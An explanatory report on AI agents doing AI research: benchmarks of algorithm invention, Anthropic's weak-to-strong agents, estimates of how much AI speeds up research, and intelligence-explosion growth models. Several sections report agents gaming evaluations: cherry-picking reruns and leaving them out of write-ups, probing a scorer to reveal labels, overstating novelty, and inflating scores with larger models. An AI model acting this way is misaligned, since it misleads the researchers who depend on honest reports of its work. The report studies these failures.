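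Even Muon relied heavily on earlier work. An optimizer's update to a layer is a matrix, which changes the layer strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Muon makes these strengths, called singular values, roughly equal. It first scales the matrix so that none exceeds 1, and then applies the same formula to each strength x five times:

new x = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

The strength of a weak direction goes from 0.1 to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. The formula raises small values quickly, although this one never settles at exactly 1. The method, Newton–Schulz iteration, comes partly from a 1933 paper. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using it in an optimizer, and Jordan and his collaborators ran experiments, many of them on CIFAR-10, to find the version that worked best.

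Agents already do this kind of experimentation. In Prime Intellect's test, Kimi K3 searched for coefficients that would bring the strengths much closer to 1. It found some, but they gave a slightly higher loss in a training run, so it rejected them. Jordan had likewise concluded that the strengths don't need to be exactly equal.

The supply of ideas is a more serious limit, because agents that recombine ideas need people, or other agents, to keep producing them. METR estimates that people needed about two hours of work for each 1% gained from an imported idea, and about eight times as long for an invented one. The figure for imported ideas doesn't include the work of whoever had the idea first. As people ran out of ideas to import, the speedrun depended more on invented ones, and in May 2026 Prime Intellect's agents needed new human records to keep improving.

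The contest's speedups also understate how useful inventions are elsewhere. Muon saved about seven minutes on a small model, but developers later adopted it for much larger ones. Adjusting the last 40 steps of one training schedule may also improve the record, but is probably useless outside the contest.

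## Can AI systems invent new methods?

AI systems have invented algorithms that specialists had failed to find for decades, mostly for problems where a proof or an exact check shows whether the answer is right. They have been much worse at inventing ways to train AI. In tests from 2026, agents handled the engineering and often started from sensible ideas, but most agents recombined known methods or abandoned good ideas too early. The main exception is a project at Anthropic, where agents worked with small models, got a score for every attempt and did far better than the researchers' baselines.

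### What counts as an invention

A model can seem to invent a method that it is recalling from its pretraining text, which includes most published research. It can also raise a score without any new idea, by tuning settings or training a larger model. A test of invention has to rule out both explanations.

Researchers can rule out recall by asking a model for a method it can't have read about. Epoch AI used a method published too recently to be in the models' training data, and a group led by researchers at Princeton used papers that were not yet public. Under both tests, a rediscovery would count as an invention. That seems fair, since a model that can find a method without having read about it could probably find some that nobody has published.

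*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. Each task gives the agent working code for at least three published methods, including the strongest one the researchers could reproduce, so remembering a known method is unlikely to produce a winning score. The agents also have no web access in the main experiments.

Each task asks for a better version of one component, such as an optimizer or a training objective. Several rules prevent the agent from improving its score in other ways:

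- The agent can edit only the code for that component. The evaluation code is locked, and so are shared settings such as the batch size. Settings that belong to the method stay open, such as the learning-rate schedule in a task about optimizers.
- The editable code is just large enough to express every published method for the problem. Lyu's team rewrote each method inside those limits and revised the task if the results didn't match the published ones.
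- A program counts the submitted model's parameters and rejects any model above a limit. When the researchers removed this limit, some agents beat the best human method by submitting a larger model.
- Every method has to work in at least three settings, which can be different datasets, environments or model sizes.

An agent can still tune the settings of its own method, so the score alone doesn't prove that it invented anything. Experts also read the submissions.

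### Rediscovering a recent training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers published in January 2026.

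*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, a method that makes better use of failed attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as GRPO, gives the model one score per attempt, so if a 300-token program fails because of one wrong index, all 300 tokens become less likely. SDPO also uses the error message that the computer often returns. The model processes its attempt again with the error message in context and assigns each token a new probability. Training then moves the model towards these probabilities, which differ most from the original ones where the mistake was.

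| Model | Access to SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| Claude Fable 5 | Text of the paper | Less than SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | Highest score, but less than SDPO's gain |

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training times and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable's technique didn't improve performance.

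Both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look useful. For example, if a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. While working, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods built on. A company using these agents would have to check every result by hand.

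The newer models' results make the test harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra apparently remembered SDPO, since it searched the starting code for the name. It built its method on a partial version of SDPO but still fell short. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several failed experiments. If a model can't get the full gain from a method it already knows, a low score may reflect its skill at implementing and testing ideas more than its ability to think of them.

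The human standard is also high, because Epoch AI chose a method that worked well enough to publish, and many human projects produce nothing comparable. A fairer comparison would give several researchers the same problem and GPU time, without telling them about SDPO. This first version has only one problem, so Sol's 15% is a rough indication at best.

### Are agents better at tuning than at inventing?

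MLS-Bench covers many more problems than Epoch AI's test, but it gave agents much less time. Each agent could take 20 actions, only three of which could be tests. Lyu and colleagues score each measurement so that the worst published method gets 0 and the best gets 50. Where a measurement has no upper limit, a method that doubles the best published method's lead over the worst gets 80. They combine the scores from different settings with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that fails in one of them. Scores of 60, 60 and 10 average 33 this way, compared with an ordinary average of 43.

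| | First test, all areas | Final, all areas | Final, language models | Final, optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human method | – | 42.6 | 43.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 34.7 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 41.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 38.1 | 29.9 |

(The human figures are below 50 because different published methods win on different measurements.)

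No model matched the best human methods on average, but three of the five beat the best human method in optimisation, an area that includes optimizers and the automated search for settings. Gemini also matched the best human method on language models. These two areas matter more for the cost of training AI than most of the other ten.

Lyu and colleagues compared tuning with invention by asking the agent either to produce a scientific innovation or to optimise the program by any engineering means. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and Qwen did better with the engineering instructions, especially after several rounds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest models, did about equally well with either. So tuning was easier than invention mainly for the weaker models, and the difference may shrink further as models improve. The benchmark *InnovatorBench* tested older models, such as GPT-5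 and Claude 4, and also found them promising on research tasks that mostly require code but weak on tasks about algorithms.

The experts who read the MLS-Bench submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why they should help. DeepSeek and Qwen tended to search for better settings and present the results as discoveries. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but exaggerated how new they were. Agents whose code resembled the stronger published methods also tended to score higher, as one would expect if much of their success came from imitation.

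More computing power helped only on the easier tasks. On a harder deep-learning task, extra attempts and rounds of experiments stopped helping before the agent matched the best human method. Evolutionary search and further training of the model led the system to fit its methods to the settings it could see. The researchers showed it its scores in two settings and hid those from a third, and the visible scores held steady or rose while the hidden ones fell.

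Another experiment tested whether agents can choose which experiments to run. On five pretraining tasks, an agent normally got three runs of a model with 345 million parameters. Lyu's team let it divide the compute for the first two runs among smaller models, with as few as 51 million parameters. If each run used the same amount of text, that compute could train 13 of the smallest models. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of this compute. Claude Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse. Planning small experiments to learn about a larger model is a central part of pretraining research, so this weakness could matter more to a company than a shortage of ideas.

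All five models are from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Three tests also allow far less experimentation than the nearly nine days Fable 5 spent on its best run in Prime Intellect's optimizer contest. That contest didn't produce a fundamentally new method either.

### Research questions without a score

Much of AI research has no single number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work with "shadow evaluations," which used two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not made public. An agent investigated each paper's central question and wrote its own paper, which one of the original authors then graded.

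One question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, has changed in character. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for GPUs.

The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly justified experiments, conclusions that the evidence didn't support, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what the agents had found. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

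Engineering problems didn't stop the agents. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and compiled complete papers, though people had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Most of the study's 12 surveyed collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, so the hypotheses weren't the problem either. The agents dropped them too soon. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

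A separate reviewing agent rejected every draft and found many of the flaws that the human graders later criticised. The authoring agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that reliably recognised good research could supply the reward for reinforcement learning. They also point out that this one hasn't been shown to do so, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

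Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. One likely reason is that the agents had no numerical score to inflate, though the two tests also used different models, which may explain some of the difference.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had spent months on their own answers, while the agents had six days. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the reviewing agent's criticisms closely matched the graders'. The bigger uncertainty is how much this kind of research matters for AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.

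### Agents that outperformed researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic's agents did far better on a research problem that did have a score. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels, some of which are wrong. The aim is for the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Researchers study this as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

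gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four known methods themselves. Their best result was 0.23 on a task that involves predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. In the example above, that would be an accuracy of 64.6%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, or 79.4% in the example. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

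Some of their methods went well beyond tuning. One, called Overlap Density, measures how well each of the teacher's labels fits the strong model's internal representation of the examples. A label fits well if similar examples have the same label, for instance. The strong model then trains only on the half of the examples whose labels fit best. This recovered 0.75 of the gap, and Wen and colleagues say people would probably not have considered the idea.

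The gap between the agents' 0.97 and the two human researchers' 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage. The researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and did not try to invent new ones. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the strong model train on its own predictions, and made slower progress.

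The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test. Some changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten for the entire project.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks. The best one also worked for judging both mathematical answers and computer code, while the other worked for mathematics but not for code. This is good evidence that the agents had found at least one useful method, although the score of 0.97 may be too high.

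Wen's team tried another successful method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own predictions, then corrects the labels and retrains. The best version improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. Sonnet's predictions on the production examples, at least as the team measured them, were too weak to correct many labels. The team suspects that a better way of getting those predictions might have worked. They apparently didn't try the 0.97 method at this scale, so it's still unclear whether the agents' best work would carry over.

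A follow-up from August 2026 is more encouraging. Anthropic (2026) reports that its agents found a training method that made small models less deceptive, and that the method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. That model had only 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The agents' ideas also beat those of experienced researchers, but the comparison favours the agents because it measures the average of their best ideas against the average human idea.

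### Algorithms that come with a proof

In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary search system that also sped up a Gemini kernel, found a new way to multiply small matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though with more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method, which is for matrices of complex numbers, takes 48.

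The saving grows when a program applies the scheme repeatedly to larger matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows can be divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks six times, so the new scheme needs (48/49)⁶ = 88% as many multiplications as Strassen's. This is a mathematical advance, but it doesn't make AI training faster. Chips have circuits designed for the schoolbook method, and the extra additions and memory traffic would take more time than the saved multiplications. AlphaEvolve's better block sizes for the Gemini kernel, only a tuning improvement, saved Google far more computing time.

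AI systems made a much larger theoretical discovery in October 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found a faster kind of algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three variables in each condition. Trying every combination of true and false for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Theorists had reduced this to roughly 1.31ⁿ, but each extra variable still multiplied the time by a fixed factor. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that no algorithm could avoid this, a claim known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

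Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The algorithm is subexponential, meaning that the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. Subexponential algorithms can still be extremely slow. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2^50,000 steps for a million variables. Anthropic's algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

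The algorithm won't make any practical solver faster. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that it beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write down such a problem. Existing solvers handle large industrial problems by using clause learning to exploit the problems' structure, and a better worst-case guarantee doesn't help with that.

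The discovery could still have practical consequences, because theorists had used the hypothesis and a stronger version of it to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm. For example, they used the stronger version to argue that computing attention exactly takes time roughly proportional to the square of the text's length. The discovery also disproves the stronger version, so that argument fails. Researchers have one less reason to think a much faster exact method is impossible, but they still have to find one.

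### Why does a proof make invention easier?

An exact check lets an AI system try a huge number of bad ideas without accepting any of them. To verify a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, a program checks 4,096 simple equations, which takes a fraction of a second. The proof checker Lean provided an exact check for Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. Anthropic labels the paper as only partly understood by people, but that doesn't make the proof less reliable. Epoch AI, by contrast, had to read its agents' work to discover that the claimed improvements were mostly noise.

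A proof also settles whether a method works at larger scales. The scheme with 48 multiplications works on matrices of any size, because a large matrix can be split into blocks that are multiplied in the same way. Researchers have no similar argument that an optimizer which helps a model with 124 million parameters will help one with a trillion.

Lyu and colleagues partly solve this problem by using a small experiment in MLS-Bench only if it ranks the published methods in the same order as the original, larger experiments did. This would expose many misleading tests, but it works less well for a truly new method, which may respond to scale differently from all the older ones. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a small test that ranked several kinds of LSTM correctly might still have badly underestimated that advantage.

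A numerical score is not enough by itself, because Epoch AI's task and MLS-Bench also had scores. Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem was easier in other ways. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents had time for hundreds. The improvement was large enough to distinguish from noise. The starting point also left a lot of room for progress, while Epoch AI's agents had to beat a strong method that people had already worked on. Agents may do best on problems that have a fast test and that few people have tried to solve.

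Models also get far more practice at mathematics because answers there are quicker to check. Their results in mathematics may also look better because of differences in which models were used and which attempts were made public. An internal Anthropic research model found the 3-SAT algorithm, while the agents in the research tests were publicly available models on budgets of a few thousand dollars. Researchers who run a benchmark report its failures, but a company has little reason to announce the open problems its model couldn't solve. Running the same internal Anthropic model on InnovationEval with a similar budget would help show how much of the gap comes from the type of problem.

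For now, people supply much of the judgement that these tests found lacking. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. This division of labour suits the agents' strengths. A researcher who can turn a vague question into a fast, reliable test could hand the rest of the search to agents, as Wen and colleagues did.

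AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises the possibility that more targeted training might also improve the agents' own judgement, but warns that compute and the need for real-world data could then become the bottleneck. Compute is already a bottleneck for methods whose value appears only in large models. An agent with excellent judgement would waste fewer experiments, but it would still have to run large ones to test these methods.

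## How much has AI sped up AI research as a whole so far?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging several times as much code as two years earlier, but a detailed outside estimate was that AI had made overall AI progress only 15–20% faster. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the change. Public benchmark scores also point to some acceleration. Neither METR's estimate nor the benchmark scores show whether the acceleration came from tuning, new methods or better data.

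### Why much faster engineering gives slightly faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the spring estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). He judged that AI tools were as useful to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times faster would have been. He put the speedup in overall AI progress at only 1.15–1.2, for three reasons:

- Engineering is only part of research labour, which also includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
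- Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI tools don't give them more of it.
- Some progress comes from larger training runs and spending on data, which would continue without better algorithms.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives rough formulas for the second and third steps:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

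AI progress = 2/3 × software progress + 1/3

Each term is a speedup, so 1 means no change. If researchers work twice as fast with the same GPUs, software improves 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. The second formula holds the growth of training runs constant. Suppose effective compute doubles three times a year, twice because of software and once because of larger runs. If software progress becomes 1.23 times as fast, the total rises from 3 doublings a year to 3.46, a speedup of 1.15.

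| | Greenblatt's April estimate | Staff 4 times as fast | Needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.6 | – | – |
| All research labour | about 1.45 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Software progress | 1.23 | 2.14 | 2.5 |
| AI progress | 1.15 | 1.76 | 2 |

The 1.45 figure is inferred from Greenblatt's slightly later estimates of 1.75 for engineering and 1.55 for all labour. If all labour had sped up by the full factor of 1.6, AI progress would be 1.2 times as fast, which is the top of his range.

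The exponents are guesses, and they matter a lot for large speedups. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. With those values, AI progress would be 2.1 or 1.3 times as fast if staff worked four times as fast.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's own figures look much higher. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. It also expects the true gain in March was somewhat below 4 times, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

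The wording of such a question can change the answer several-fold. Suppose an engineer spends three days on essential work and two days having an agent build dashboards that would have taken 20 days by hand. Without AI, all of this would have taken 23 days instead of 5, a speedup of 4.6. But if the dashboards are only as valuable as three days of essential work, the engineer has produced six days' worth of value in five, a gain of 1.2. Greenblatt's 1.6 is meant to measure this gain in value. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked about speed and value separately, and the median answers were about 3 for speed and 1.4–2 for value.

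People also misjudge their own speed. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but METR concluded in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by estimating productivity from the increase in code output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, 8 times as much code then makes them 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as productive.

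Overall productivity rises by a factor of 2.75 to 2.91, whether or not extra code can easily make up for other work. If it can't, researchers will have moved most of their time to other tasks, so producing 8 times as much code in the time left would require coding to be about 23 times faster. If it can, they will have spent more time coding, which would need to be only about 5 times faster.

The quality of the code matters more. In METR's experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting for the extra lines lowers the productivity gain to a factor of about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

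By Greenblatt's first formula, a productivity gain of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. Kwa doesn't apply the second formula, which would reduce the speedup in AI progress to about 1.5. Kwa's central estimate of the productivity gain, 2.5, would give a speedup of 1.4.

Epoch AI found a similar trend at OpenAI. It had language models estimate how long each code change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of daily contributions would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

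### Have capabilities improved faster?

A better test of the effect on progress is whether the models are improving faster. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four capability measures. It checked how well each curve predicted later models, then added another data point and repeated the test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved 2–3 times as fast. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Progress there was steady, although the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

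AI research assistants probably didn't cause this acceleration. It began around September 2024, and Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code until early 2025. The rate of progress on these measures more than doubled after people found a way to train models to reason. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the computing power used to answer questions, because all three increased within a few months.

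Later scores suggest a second acceleration, though less clearly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rose by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Extrapolating that trend gave a best score of about 168 in mid-November 2026 (90% interval 164–174). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

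A score of 174 is about five months ahead of the trend, but only at the edge of the interval. Three months earlier, the best public model was 2 points behind the trend. A few months of scores can therefore make progress look much faster or slower than it is.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5–2.8. METR had access to unreleased models' scores and other internal data. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included interviews with about fifteen Anthropic employees.

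Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

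Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table compares the best models available at the start and end of each period.

| | ECI points per year, early 2024 to autumn 2025 | ECI points per year, autumn 2025 to November 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 12.9 | 24.3 | 1.9 |
| Best model from any developer | 14.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 |

These ratios are close to METR's 1.9 and 1.4, but they depend heavily on one score. If Fable 5.2 had scored 171, which is within the usual margin of error, the ratios would be about 1.7 and 1.3. Part of Anthropic's gain also seems to come from catching up with OpenAI, whose best model was more than 3 points ahead of Anthropic's in October 2025.

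METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this because, METR says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of that level at under 4%.

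Anthropic's published estimates also rose during the year. In April, it said AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. In June, it still considered Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at AI research and development. In an August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5.

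### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Greenblatt estimated an AI speedup of 1.55 in April, and the AI Futures Project later cited a private estimate from him of 1.7. By his formulas, a speedup of 1.7 requires staff to work about 3.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires software progress to be 2–3 times as fast, and therefore labour to be 4–9 times as fast if labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Sustaining that pace while ideas get harder to find would raise the labour figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12, which is consistent with this, but self-reports have been unreliable before.

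Extra computing power for experiments could explain the gap between these estimates. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but a company can also give its researchers more GPUs for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, staff with no extra GPUs must work 5.3 times as fast to double AI progress. If they also have 2.5 times as much experiment compute as they otherwise would, they need to work only 2.5 times as fast, which matches Kwa's central estimate.

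Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for R&D compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentive to buy more experiment compute as its researchers get faster. Figures for how much compute Anthropic used would be better evidence.

### What kind of improvement caused it?

A higher capability score, like a lower pretraining loss, can have many causes. Claude Mythos Preview scored unusually well on Anthropic's index in the spring, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists four possible explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that help with many tasks, and faster research thanks to AI. Todd found the first two most plausible.

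METR's finding about training compute makes larger training runs a less likely cause. It also makes faster kernels less likely as a direct cause, because their effect counts as extra training compute. Kernel speedups are also too small to explain much of a doubling. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, twice the rate means growing a hundredfold, which requires an extra factor of ten. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would supply a factor of 1.5. Faster kernels could still help indirectly by letting researchers run more experiments on the same GPUs.

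That leaves tuning, new methods and data, and the public evidence doesn't separate them. Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" may include all three.

There is slightly more evidence about whether AI is speeding up engineering or supplying research ideas. Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was mostly in engineering. It has also tested models' research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice. Models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was told how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model's proposal was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at spotting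 poor decisions, but the test doesn't show that they could direct a project.

Companies could answer the question more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separately tracks lines of code, experiments, how researchers spend their time, and a capability index. A list of the changes that went into each new model would be even more useful if it gave each change's compute-equivalent gain, its type (kernel, setting, method or dataset), and whether a person or an agent proposed it.

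## What does each kind of gain imply for forecasts?

With a fixed stock of chips, faster kernels would bring AI progress forward by roughly 10 to 20 months, including the effect of the extra research they make possible, but then the gains would run out. New methods that work at any scale could keep progress accelerating, as long as AI researchers improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. Gains from methods that need ever larger training runs would mostly come only after more chips became available. Forecasters disagree about a software intelligence explosion partly because they disagree about which kind of gain produced past progress.

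### A growth model for automated research

Most forecasts use a model from growth economics. If S is the efficiency of AI software and R is the total research effort so far, then:

S = constant × R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, which is 1.6 if r is 0.7, 2 if r is 1, and 2.8 if r is 1.5.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it, the effort available each year grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The length of each doubling then follows in three steps:

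1. To double S, cumulative effort R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. The AI researchers now supply effort twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
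|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.4 months | 3 weeks | 26 months |

With r at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 29 months, which is impossible in reality. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, so the model is more useful for predicting whether progress would accelerate than where it would stop.

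### Estimating r from past progress

To estimate r, researchers count how many times efficiency doubled over some period and divide by the number of times research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson did this for several fields. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a model at a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They estimated that r is between 1 and 4 and concluded that an explosion is plausible.

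Later estimates are lower and very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r at 1.9 for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.1–3.2, and at 1.3 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.7–2.1. They measured effort by counting authors on published papers, which misses most of the work inside AI companies.

The answer also depends on the estimate of software progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that research staff at frontier companies grows by a factor of about 2.4 each year. The table combines that figure with several estimates of software progress.

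| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess for all training | 10 | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the compute needed to run models | 2.5 | 1.07 |
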